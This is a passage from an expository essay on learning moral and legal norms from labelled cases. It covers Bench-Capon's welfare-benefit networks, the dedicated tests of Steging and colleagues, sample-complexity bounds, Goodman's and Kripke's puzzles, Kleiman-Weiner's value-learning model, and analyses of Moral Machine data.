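Even 25 may be too many. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment and published the range of values for each input. In its version, ineligible claimants fail 4.1 conditions on average. A claimant with random details meets the contributions condition 3 times in 16, the capital condition about 3 times in 10, and the spouse and absence conditions half the time each. Multiplying these rates gives about a 1.4 percent chance of meeting all four.

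So only about six of the 400 claimants designed to fail on age or distance pass the other four conditions. These are the only training cases where the four-condition rule and the full rule give different labels. Getting all of them wrong adds only a quarter of a percentage point to a network's error rate, so training does little to correct the mistake, as with METHAD's rare refusals.

### More cases, or different cases

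Steging and colleagues measured the problem with test sets, each made up of cases that a program can classify reliably only if it has learned one particular condition. In the age test, 40,000 claimants meet all five other conditions and differ in age and sex. The distance test does the same for distance and type of patient.

They also varied the training data, using either 2,400 or 50,000 cases. Some networks learned from the original mix, in which ineligible claimants could fail several conditions, and others from single-failure cases, in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times. The table gives the average accuracy of the network with one hidden layer.

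| Training cases | Test on original mix | Test on single-failure cases | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, original mix | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, original mix | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400, single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

With 2,400 cases from the original mix, the network did no better on distance than a program that approves everybody. It did worse on age than a program that rejects everybody, which would have scored 57.5 percent.

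Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little. The three networks trained on 50,000 cases from the original mix scored between 81.0 and 83.5 percent on single-failure cases. A program that checked exactly four conditions would score 83.3 percent, because it would approve all eligible claimants and reject four of the six ineligible groups. By the same calculation as before, 50,000 cases include roughly 117 separating cases, which is still only about one in 430.

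Changing the cases made a much bigger difference. In a single-failure training set of 2,400, all 400 claimants who fail on age or distance are separating cases. A network trained on this set scored over 20 points higher on both dedicated tests than one trained on 50,000 original cases. With 50,000 single-failure cases, all three networks scored between 95.7 and 98.5 percent on the dedicated tests, and their output changed at the correct ages for men and women.

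A developer choosing by the ordinary held-out test would have kept the worse network. On the original mix of cases, the network trained on 2,400 single-failure cases scored 96.1 percent, while the one that had barely learned the age and distance conditions scored 99.0 percent. Bench-Capon had already tried training on single-failure cases in 1993. The resulting network learned the correct five-year gap between the age thresholds for men and women, but both thresholds were still 15 years too low.

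To check whether networks of this size could learn the two conditions, Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant inputs. Networks trained on 50,000 of these simpler cases scored at least 97.7 percent on both dedicated tests, even when ineligible claimants could fail both conditions. Removing so much at once makes it hard to tell which change helped. But the networks trained on 50,000 single-failure cases had all 64 inputs and did nearly as well, so the main obstacle was probably that claimants failed several conditions at once.

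Whether real cases would cause the same trouble depends on who brings them. Bench-Capon suggests that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real claimants would tend to fail narrowly and on only one or two conditions. Real data would then be more like the single-failure cases, though he notes that this assumes claimants understand the conditions. METHAD's developers had to add more cases in which interests conflict, even though ethics committees would also seem likely to see such cases.

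### Dutch tort law

The welfare benefit was designed to be difficult, so Steging and colleagues also tested a real rule. Under articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, a person must repair damage if five conditions hold: there is damage, the person's act caused it, the act was unlawful, the act is imputable to the person, and the violated norm is meant to protect against that kind of damage. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from a cause for which the person is answerable by law or common opinion.

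Ten yes-or-no inputs describe each case, so there are 1,024 possible cases, and the person has a duty to repair the damage in 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 examples, enough to include nearly every possible case, made almost no mistakes. Networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about 35 percent of the possible cases, correctly classified 98 to 99 percent of similar cases and 97 to 98 percent of all 1,024.

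The dedicated test for imputability has 128 cases, 112 imputable and 16 not, and every other condition holds in all of them. The networks scored 91 to 94 percent, not much higher than the 87.5 percent they would have scored by finding a duty in every case. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability".

The cause appears to be the same as in the welfare experiment. Any one of three grounds makes an act imputable, so among all possible cases imputability seldom fails, and when it does, another condition usually fails too. Of the 912 cases without a duty, only 16 fail on imputability alone. Each training set was half cases with a duty and half cases without one. On that mix, a program that never checked imputability would score 99.1 percent, mislabelling only about four of its 500 training cases.

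However, the published figures for the imputability test are inconsistent. In one table, the network with three hidden layers has an average output of 0.875 for the 16 cases that are not imputable, where the output should be 0. Steging and colleagues interpret this as a wrong answer in 87.5 percent of those cases. That would be 14 mistakes in 128 cases, or 89.1 percent accuracy, but their accuracy table gives 91.45 percent.

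The figures for unlawfulness are further apart. The average output on the 56 lawful cases is 0.018, which implies about one mistake in the 168 cases of that test, or an accuracy of 99.4 percent. The accuracy table gives 92.96 percent, or about 12 mistakes. All of them must be in lawful cases, since the average output for unlawful cases is 1. If a lawful case counts as a mistake when its output is at least 0.5, 12 mistakes would raise the average for lawful cases to at least 0.1.

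One possible explanation is that the outputs come from a single run and the accuracies from all 50. The value 0.875 is exactly 14 out of 16, and 0.018 is 1 out of 56. If the accuracy figures are right, the networks with one and three hidden layers misjudged roughly 70 percent of the cases that were not imputable, and the network with two misjudged about 45 percent. "Largely ignored" would then be fair for the networks with one and three hidden layers but too strong for the network with two. The networks also had more trouble with unlawfulness than the output table suggests.

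The formulas also contain a smaller error, a swap that puts fault, law and common opinion under "unlawfulness" and the violations under "imputability". The sizes of the dedicated test sets match the statute, so the tests seem to have used the correct conditions.

### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues turned their approach into a general test, which they compare to the unit tests that software developers use to check one component of a program at a time. It has three steps:

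1. Measure the program's accuracy in the usual way, and continue if it is high enough.
2. With the help of someone who knows the domain, build a dedicated test set for each part of the rule that matters.
3. Run the program on these sets and compare its output with the correct answers.

If the program does badly on one of the sets, the developer can redesign the training cases and retrain the program. The method works with any kind of learner because it uses only inputs and outputs.

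Its weakness is the second step, because building the age test required knowing that the benefit has an age condition and where the threshold lies. Bench-Capon argues that both the test and the repair depend on prior knowledge, without which nobody could tell that the four conditions the networks had found were not the whole rule. Someone who knows the whole rule has little need to train a network. In a later paper, Steging and colleagues acknowledge that a program with the rule written into it would beat their networks on accuracy, soundness and ease of explanation.

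The test is still useful to someone who knows only part of the rule. Someone who knows that the benefit is for pensioners, but doesn't know the contributions or capital conditions, could take an approved claimant of 70, change the age to 20 and see whether the program still approves the claim. But they can't test for a condition that nobody has thought of. With moral norms, experts may also disagree about the right answer in the cases that would make the best test.

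Looking inside the network does not solve this. Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, with the verdict as its input and the facts of the case as its outputs, to find which facts went with eligibility. Most of the relevant facts stood out, but two irrelevant inputs ranked above the claimant's sex. Distance barely registered, understandably, because its significance depends on the type of patient.

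In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) tried the newer tools SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input affects a program's output. They found that a program could be accurate, and the tools could pick out the relevant inputs, even when the program hadn't learned the rule. Age clearly affected the output of Bench-Capon's retrained network, for example, but its threshold for women was 45 instead of 60.

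### Were the networks just too small?

An obvious objection is that these networks were tiny and the repair worked. The largest had 37 hidden units, and it came close to learning the rule from labels alone when given suitable cases. This is evidence that labelled cases can teach a norm, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the cases.

Later work by the same group strengthens the case for the repair. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) used a model of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each invented case has 32 yes-or-no facts, which determine five issues, and the verdict is "violation" only if all five hold. Each training set contained 5,000 cases. The scores below range from −100 to 100, where 0 is no better than chance.

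| Training cases | Ordinary test | Issue 3 test | Issue 5 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several issues can fail | 99.49 | 93.09 | 94.94 |
| At most one issue fails | 99.90 | 98.34 | 99.08 |

The networks learned the other three, simpler issues almost perfectly from either training set. The gaps were much smaller than in the welfare experiment, and this time the redesigned cases also improved the ordinary score.

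Steging and colleagues then gave the training data problems that are common in real legal data. They cut the number of training cases to as few as 10, reversed some of the facts, or marked facts as missing. The redesigned cases generally kept their advantage until about 30 percent of the facts were wrong. The advantage was largest with small training sets, which is encouraging for ethics, where METHAD had only 69 cases. But the researchers still needed the full rule to generate the redesigned cases. They also reversed only facts, and they suggest that reversing labels might be more realistic.

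Learners other than neural networks have had similar trouble with the welfare data. Steging, Renooij and colleagues review several attempts in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*. HeRo, a program that searches for rules with exceptions, was highly accurate but left out the contributions condition altogether, which Bench-Capon's networks had learned. A method that looks for facts that tend to occur together struggled with distance, even after researchers had removed the irrelevant inputs.

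A third program learned ordinary if-then rules, and an expert explained why the cases it misclassified should have had the opposite label. After six explanations, its rules were very accurate, with only the distance threshold slightly off. Like someone who builds a dedicated test set, the expert supplied knowledge of the rule.

Researchers who reuse the welfare cases do not always check whether a learner has learned the rule behind the labels. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) trained learners on 2,000 of these cases and measured their accuracy, but left a thorough evaluation of their reasoning outside its scope.

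### What is known about language models

Large language models are a stronger test of the "too small" reply because they are much larger than the 1993 networks. They also draw on information those networks lacked. A model trained on text about pensions might apply an age limit whether or not the labels reflect one.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) is the recent study closest to Bench-Capon's design. Models see objects labelled according to a logical rule and decide whether further objects belong to the same class. The study measures the share of correct labels over all the objects and over the last quarter, when the model has more information about the rule. Like the 99 percent in the welfare experiment, a high score on either measure could come from a simpler rule that agrees with the true rule on nearly all the objects shown.

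Two other studies give the model the rule and test whether it can apply it, which is arguably easier than learning the rule from labelled cases. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, set puzzles in which witnesses should be believed unless someone testifies that they are lying. On simple chains of accusations, GPT-4o-mini was right 54 percent of the time, when answering "yes" to everything would have scored 52 percent. The models in that study date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

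Language models can still reach correct decisions with incomplete reasoning. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models written rules and the facts of a case, then checked both the decisions and the reasoning behind them. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. One cites a missed deadline but overlooks a valid waiver of that deadline, while the other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because it isn't covered. Depending on the model, 24.8 to 76.7 percent of correct decisions had incomplete or inconsistent grounds.

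These percentages overstate the number of bad decisions. A claim that fails one condition is ineligible even if it meets the others, so a model can correctly stop there, but the benchmark may still count its reasoning as incomplete. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produced the answer. The benchmark does show that gaps in reasoning are hard to detect. Among correct answers, the best of eighteen existing evaluators scored 57 percent at telling complete from incomplete reasoning, where guessing would score 50 percent. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained for this task scored 69 percent.

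For a fairer comparison with the welfare experiment, researchers could train a current language model on the original mix of cases and then run the age and distance tests. The inputs would need neutral names, such as "input 7" instead of "age". If they kept their ordinary names and the model passed, much of its success would come from what it already knew about pensions, because only about six of the 2,400 labels fit the full rule better than the four-condition one.

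## What must a learner assume to get from cases to a norm?

In the hospital example, two yes-or-no inputs allowed sixteen rules, four of which fitted both labelled cases. More generally, *n* yes-or-no inputs give 2^n possible cases. A norm gives one of two verdicts in each case, so there are 2^(2^n) possible norms.

| Yes-or-no inputs | Possible cases | Possible norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
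| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1024, a number with 309 digits |

Each newly labelled case fixes one verdict and halves the number of norms that fit. After *m* different cases, 2^(2^n − m) norms remain, so only one norm is left only when every possible case has been labelled. Training sets usually fall far short. The tort law experiment had ten inputs, and the smaller training sets of Steging and colleagues contained about 362 of the 1,024 possible cases. That leaves about 2^662 norms, a 200-digit number.

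The labels alone also give no guidance on the other 662 cases. For each one, exactly half of the remaining norms impose a duty to repair the damage. A program that picked one of these norms at random would get the 362 training cases right and, on average, half of the others, or about 68 percent of all cases. The networks got 97 to 98 percent right. Their design or training must have made some norms more likely than others, which is called an inductive bias. For tort law, this bias mostly led to the right verdicts. A different bias can lead to different norms, and researchers have trained two models that learned different values from the same examples.

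Most of the 2^662 norms are patternless lists of verdicts that nobody would defend, so their number is no reason to give up on learning. But a learner needs something besides the labels to rule them out, and some wrong norms that fit the labels do have a pattern. In the hospital example, one such norm was to treat whenever the benefit is large.

### Emeralds and sums

A learner can't settle on a norm just by choosing the simplest one that fits the cases, because which norm is simplest depends on the terms used to state it. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" illustrates the problem. Every emerald examined so far is green. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, so the same observations seem to support both the prediction that an emerald first examined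 after that date will be green and the prediction that it will be blue. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires a date, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that somebody who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (published online in 2022) argues that this does not solve the riddle.

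The same difficulty arises for the hospital's program. Suppose it is designed to favor rules that use a single input. With benefit and consent as inputs, two such rules fit the training cases: treat if the benefit is large, and treat if the patient consents. Now suppose the developer replaces consent with "match", which is "yes" when a patient accepts a large benefit or refuses a small one. No information is lost, since benefit and match together determine consent. But the consent rule now needs both inputs, so the benefit rule is the only single-input rule that fits. The program would therefore treat patients who refuse a large benefit. If the developer had recorded consent and match instead, the same preference for single-input rules would have led the program to respect their refusal.

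In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a related problem about what the teacher meant. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit plus and quus equally well, so Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant plus, and that 68 + 57 should be 125. A memorised instruction does not settle this, because its words are open to odd interpretations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists other candidates that Kripke rejects, including the simplicity of addition and the person's disposition to give the sum. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, Kripke's sceptic holds that there is no fact about which rule the person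 was following, so the doubt is not about memory or knowledge. An ethicist who has judged 69 cases is in the same position, because those verdicts fit many norms.

In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, a community may say that someone means addition by "plus" if that person's answers agree with everybody else's in enough cases. Kripke therefore does not conclude that people mean nothing by their words. Applied to ethics, this solution would bring two of the aims of teaching values closer together, since the norm behind the labels would depend partly on how competent people go on to judge new cases. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* calls it strange that Kripke describes the problem as highly original while comparing it with Goodman's, among others.

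Children learn to add and to recognise green things despite both puzzles. They tend to continue from examples in the same way as their teachers. A program has to get an equivalent tendency from its inputs, its design or its earlier training.

### How many cases are enough?

If a learner considers only a limited set of norms, a modest number of cases can be enough. Learning theory has a standard result for a hypothesis space *H* that is finite and contains the true norm. Let ε be the share of cases that the developer is willing to get wrong, and δ the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse norm than that. A learner that picks any norm fitting all its training cases will meet this standard if the number of cases, *m*, satisfies

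*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

where |*H*| is the number of norms in the space and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof starts with a norm that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases. The chance that it fits one randomly drawn case is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits all *m* is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such norms, so the chance that any of them fits all the training cases is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

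The table sets both ε and δ to 0.05, meaning the developer wants to be 95 percent sure that the norm is right in at least 95 percent of cases.

| What the learner can choose among | Number of norms | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| All rules over two yes-or-no inputs | 16 | about 115 |
| Six interests, each with one of five possible weights | 15,625 | about 253 |
| All norms over ten yes-or-no inputs | 2^1024 | about 14,300 |

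The middle row is encouraging for teaching values by example, because an ethics committee could label 253 cases. The formula uses the logarithm of the number of norms, so a seventh interest would add only about 32 more. In the bottom row, most of the 14,300 cases would be repeats, because ten inputs allow only 1,024 different cases. If every case were equally common, the learner would almost certainly have seen all of them by then and would have no new cases to generalise to.

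The guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the training distribution. The hospital's benefit rule, wrong about one patient in a hundred, would be within the 5 percent allowed. The same rule would be wrong in 20 percent of cases at a hospital where a fifth of patients refuse highly beneficial treatment. The developer could lower ε to 0.005, which would make the benefit rule unacceptable and raise the number of cases required in the middle row to about 2,530. But no number of cases is enough if the training distribution contains no patients who refuse highly beneficial treatment.

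The result also depends on the true norm being in the hypothesis space. No weighted sum could reproduce the verdicts in MedEthEx's four training cases, so a program limited to weighted sums could never have found the true norm. Developers would notice this failure because no candidate norm would fit all four cases. With noisier labels, developers usually accept the norm that fits best, so a poor hypothesis space is harder to notice.

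### Learning how much other people count

Children learn to judge situations that neither they nor anyone they know has been in, although they see only a limited and untidy sample of adult decisions. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes a mathematical account of how they do this. It compares the task to learning a language, in which children also infer general rules from scattered examples. The paper makes the best case that values can be learned, because it spells out the assumptions that would make this possible and tests them in simulations. In this account, children learn from other people's decisions about whose welfare to favour, so each decision serves as a label.

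The account starts with a selfish agent, whose utility is simply the agent's own welfare. A less selfish agent also values the utility of other people:

utility = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × (the sum of each other person's welfare times that person's interest weight)

γ is a number between 0 and 1, and at 0 the agent is entirely selfish. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call these utilities recursive because one person's utility becomes part of another's. Repeating the step produces an agent who also cares about the people others care about.

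The model derives the weight a person puts on each individual's interests from six principles, each with its own weight. They cover oneself, kin, members of one's group, all people, people with whom one has a direct relationship of give and take, and members of a wider cooperative community. If somebody puts a weight of 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on the group and 0.1 on all people, a cousin in the same group counts for 0.6 and an unrelated outsider for 0.1. A learner that knows these three numbers can predict how that person will treat a newborn cousin. If the learner instead estimated a separate weight for every pair of people, it would need 380 weights for a society of 20, and none of them would help with a newcomer. The model can also add a personal attachment, such as love for a particular person, that the principles do not explain.

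People do not always choose the option with the highest utility, so the model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × utility). When β is 0, people choose at random. As β grows, they choose the best option more often.

These assumptions let a learner draw strong conclusions from very little evidence. Suppose helping a stranger lowers a person's welfare by 4 units and raises the stranger's by 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the person's utility be their own welfare plus the stranger's welfare multiplied by an interest weight. The learner initially assigns equal probability to a weight of 0.2 and a weight of 0.6. Helping has a utility of 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2 at the lower weight and 0.6 × 10 − 4 = +2 at the higher, while doing nothing has a utility of 0. With β set to 1, a person helps 12 percent of the time at the lower weight and 88 percent of the time at the higher. Bayes'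 rule, which revises probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the following results.

| What the learner has seen | Probability that the weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| One act of help | 0.88 |
| Two acts of help | 0.98 |
| One act of help and one refusal | 0.50 |

The choice of case still matters. If the helper lost only 1 unit by helping, helping would be worthwhile at either weight, and one act of help would raise the probability that the weight is 0.6 to only 0.58. Separating cases, in which the two weights lead to different actions, are more informative.

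Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues make the inference hierarchical by assuming that people in the same group have similar weights, scattered around a group average that the learner doesn't know either. The learner estimates each person's weights and the average together, so each decision by one member provides some evidence about all the others, including members it has never observed.

### What the simulations found

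Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two equal groups, each agent with one relative. A learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions. In some, an agent could accept a loss to give somebody else a larger gain. In others, an agent chose which of two people would benefit. The amounts were random, so no two decisions were the same. Most of the decisions came from the learner's own relative and group, as they might for a child.

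The learner quickly inferred the weights of its relative and its group, but remained very uncertain about the other group. That uncertainty is somewhat reassuring, because it had seen little of those agents. The learner also had to infer who had reciprocal relationships with whom. It soon identified the members of the cooperative community, but took longer and made more mistakes with direct relationships between pairs, because there were few of them.

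However, the simulated agents made their decisions using the same formula that the learner assumed they used. Like the sample bound, the result therefore applies only when the true norm is in the learner's hypothesis space. The learner can then recover the weights efficiently, but the simulation can't show that real people's norms are in that space. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that their implementation is unlikely to be fully correct. The implementation puts every kind of welfare on one scale, though people may refuse to trade some goods for others. It doesn't account for merit or punishment, and its weights don't change with context. A parent may favour their own child at home but should treat all the children equally when chaperoning a school trip. An appendix sketches one extension, a penalty for actions that break a moral rule whatever their consequences.

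### Which values should the learner adopt?

Working out other people's weights does not tell a learner which weights to adopt. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that people have meta-values, or preferences about what values to hold.

One of these, external alignment, moves the learner's weights towards those of people the learner values. In the simulations, a child strongly attached to a caregiver copied the caregiver's weights, while a child with a weaker attachment ended up close to the group's average. Admiration for an exemplary person can spread impartial values this way, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a charismatic dictator can spread narrow ones just as well.

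The other, internal alignment, reduces conflicts between the learner's principles and its feelings about particular people. An example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows attached to Jim, an escaped slave, although the morality he was taught gives Jim little weight. Huck can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to everyone outside his group. A learner can thus reach values that nobody around it holds, which it could not do by copying or averaging.

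The effect on a whole society depended on who became attached to whom. The researchers started with a society that cared mainly about kin and group, and let a quarter of the agents in each generation become attached to someone new. When these agents chose at random from the whole population, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When they mostly chose people they already met, the change took about ten generations. Without internal alignment, there was little or no change.

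A machine could therefore learn different values from the same observations, depending on its meta-values, which somebody has to choose. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest building machines that start with a broad set of moral principles and learn their weights from the people around them. They add that a machine with too little built-in structure will learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much may be unable to represent the values people have.

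### Inferring values from other values

Principles about kin and strangers help a learner predict how much a person counts, but the learner also has to know what is good or bad for that person. Some values never show in behaviour, such as the dislike of scorpions in the bedroom or of a catastrophe that has never happened. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting them the value generalization problem and argues that it gets harder as AI systems become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has reacted to. Statistical methods like those music services use to recommend songs need similar past cases, which don't exist for unprecedented events.

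The proposed solution relies on people valuing many things as means to other things. One example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. An outcome's total value to her is whatever value it has in itself, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose she rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks her risk is 20 percent without the vaccine and 5 percent with it. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her, even if it has no value in itself. If she thought she was already immune to the flu, being vaccinated would be worth nothing to her.

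A learner that knows what Miriam wants and believes can predict how she would value a treatment she has never heard of. It can also infer from her vaccination that she wants to avoid the flu. A learner that only assigned a value to each outcome she chose might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. It would then have no reason to expect her to stop wanting the vaccine once the flu had disappeared.

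This assumption is surely right for scorpions and catastrophes. Nearly everybody wants to avoid pain, injury and death, and a learner can use those wishes to answer many questions that no training case has covered. Inferring a person's wishes from her choices is less reliable. Miriam might have the vaccine because her employer insists or because she visits a frail grandmother, and the vaccination alone doesn't show which. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the learner use the information it already has about her wishes and beliefs to judge which reason is most likely, but this helps only if that information is accurate.

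Better prediction also does not settle whether an AI system should act on what a person wants or on what they would want if they knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether the system should help them get cigarettes. The paper also treats values as psychological facts about one person, so a complete account of what Miriam and her grandmother each want would not determine how to weigh their wants against each other.

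### When the assumptions are wrong

A strong assumption can make a learner confident of something false. In the helping example, suppose the person gives strangers a weight of only 0.2 but is being watched, and looking generous is worth 4 units to them. Helping is then worth −4 + 2 + 4 = +2, the same as for someone with a weight of 0.6. If the person helps in nine out of ten such cases, a learner that considers only the two weights will put the odds in favour of 0.6 at almost nine million to one. More observations of the same kind would make it more certain. Adding "0.2 plus a concern for appearances" to the hypothesis space would remove the false certainty, but the learner would then need to see what the person does when nobody is looking to tell the two explanations apart.

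Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that their agents don't make this sort of calculation. The agents don't plan for the future consequences of their actions, and the reciprocity principles replace any concern with reputation. Real people also make mistakes and act on impulse, which makes their behaviour even harder to interpret.

Data from the Moral Machine show the benefits and drawbacks of such assumptions when the judgments come from real people. The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The characters include children, old people, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats, and some pedestrians are crossing illegally. The site has collected roughly forty million decisions.

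Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied the hierarchical approach to these decisions. They described each outcome by abstract features such as "young", "female" or "doctor", and scored it with a weighted sum of those features. As in the simulated society, each person had their own weights, which varied around a group average. They used each person's first eight answers to predict the next five, with groups of 4 to 128 people.

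The predictions improved as the group grew, even though each person gave the same number of answers. A version that treated every person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to learn about another. A version that gave everyone the same weights improved with more people but was less accurate than the full model. Kim and colleagues also found that visitors took longer over dilemmas for which the model's predictions were closer to fifty-fifty. This is useful evidence because they had not used response times to fit the model. The assumptions seem to capture something real about how people decide, at least for this task.

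Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for what a model of this kind gets wrong. They used about 15 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two sets of pedestrians. Their model scored each side by adding up a value for each pedestrian on it, then subtracting one penalty if saving that side required the car to swerve and another if the pedestrians there were crossing illegally. For comparison, they trained a neural network that received the same information but could combine it in any way. The simple model had 22 adjustable numbers, and the network had more than three thousand.

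With little data, the simple model was more accurate than the network, because its assumptions kept it from fitting chance patterns in the sample. Its accuracy hardly changed as the data grew, while the network kept improving and overtook it. In the final comparison, on held-out dilemmas, the simple model predicted 75.6 percent of decisions correctly and the network 76.8 percent. Because people disagree, even someone who knew the majority's answer to every dilemma would have predicted only 80.4 percent correctly.

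Although the gap was only 1.2 percentage points, the simple model sometimes predicted the opposite of what most people chose. The worst cases were dilemmas in which the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In one, the simple model predicted that 69.9 percent of people would let the car hit the person, but only 30.1 percent of the 2,541 people who judged it did. The network predicted 27.2 percent.

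The model erred because it added the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and together these outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. A car that followed the model's prediction would have run over a person to spare a dog, whereas most people seem to save the human regardless of who is breaking the law. Millions of decisions had made the model's weights very precise, but more data of the same kind could not have corrected a mistake in the formula.

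Agrawal and colleagues repaired the model by adding a principle that favours humans over animals, and others for contrasts such as old against young. They then looked for the largest remaining disagreements with the network and repeated the process. After four rounds, the model matched the network's accuracy of 76.8 percent, and people could still read all its weights. The principle favouring humans needed an exception, because participants were less willing to save criminals than other people. In a follow-up experiment, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other humans. The exception improves the model's predictions of verdicts, but few ethicists would want it in the norm.

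The same data also show the danger of assuming too little. In one dilemma, 99.4 percent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues found that no more than 25.5 percent chose to kill the humans in each of 44 similar dilemmas, and concluded that the odd result was noise. A program that memorised the most common answer to each dilemma would have learned to kill the four people. The simple model's assumptions kept it from learning this bad label, and it predicted that 11.5 percent would make that choice.

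Comparing a simple model with a flexible one is therefore a good way to test assumptions, but it takes a lot of data. The network needed a large sample to reveal the simple model's mistakes, and METHAD's developers had 69 cases. The comparison also can only reveal mistakes in how a model combines its inputs. Participants in the Moral Machine knew almost nothing about the cartoon pedestrians they judged, and both models received the same few facts. In a real accident or hospital, other facts would matter too, and neither model would have inputs for them.

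## Can everything that matters in a case be written down as an input?

A program's inputs may leave out the fact that decides a case. Suppose a hospital describes each patient by three inputs: how much a treatment would help, whether the patient consents, and whether the patient is mentally capable of deciding. Two patients refuse a blood transfusion that would save their lives.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
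|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Large | Large |
| Consent | No | No |
| Capacity | Full | Full |
| Not recorded | Has held the same religious belief for years | Her family has threatened to disown her if she accepts blood |
| Right verdict | Accept the refusal | Speak to her alone before accepting it |

The program receives the same inputs for both patients, so it returns the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. More data does not help. If nine in ten patients with this description refuse freely, the program does best by accepting every refusal, and it is then wrong about 10 patients in a hundred and 100,000 in a million. In general, if a share *p* of the cases with one description deserve one verdict and the rest deserve the other, no program given only that description can be right about a larger share of them than the greater of *p* and 1 − *p*.

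GenEth prompts the ethicist for help when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, whereas a learner that minimises its average error treats the rarer verdict as noise. Neither would detect a problem if every patient in the training set had refused freely, because the labels would be consistent. The mistakes would begin only when the hospital admitted somebody like patient B.

A missing input is also hard to tell apart from ordinary disagreement. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on Moral Machine dilemmas. Its inputs were who is affected, how many people there are and which outcome they belong to. It reached 77 percent accuracy, about the same as Agrawal and colleagues' network. The remaining errors could arise because people disagree about the same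 facts or because something unrecorded affects their answers. At least part of the explanation is that the inputs leave out who is answering, since Kim and colleagues predicted decisions better when they gave each visitor separate weights.

The hospital could address this by adding a fourth input, "under pressure from others". But it would then need more inputs for other cases, such as a patient who has misunderstood the diagnosis or one who changed her mind an hour ago. Moral philosophers have long asked whether such additions ever end.

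### Reasons that change sides

Moral generalists hold that morality is best understood through principles, and moral particularists deny this. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. This view is called holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates it with the example of a funny remark. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but it may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive, and it may be an even stronger reason than usual if the mood is unduly sombre.

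Holism is a problem for a program that gives each input a fixed weight, because "funny" would then always count in the same direction. But a program can let inputs interact. One of the sixteen rules over two yes-or-no inputs permits a remark only if it is funny and inoffensive, and a neural network can represent far more complicated dependencies. Generalists similarly argue that principles can include exceptions. If killing an attacker in self-defence seems to refute the principle that killing is wrong, a defender of principles can write in the exception, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes.

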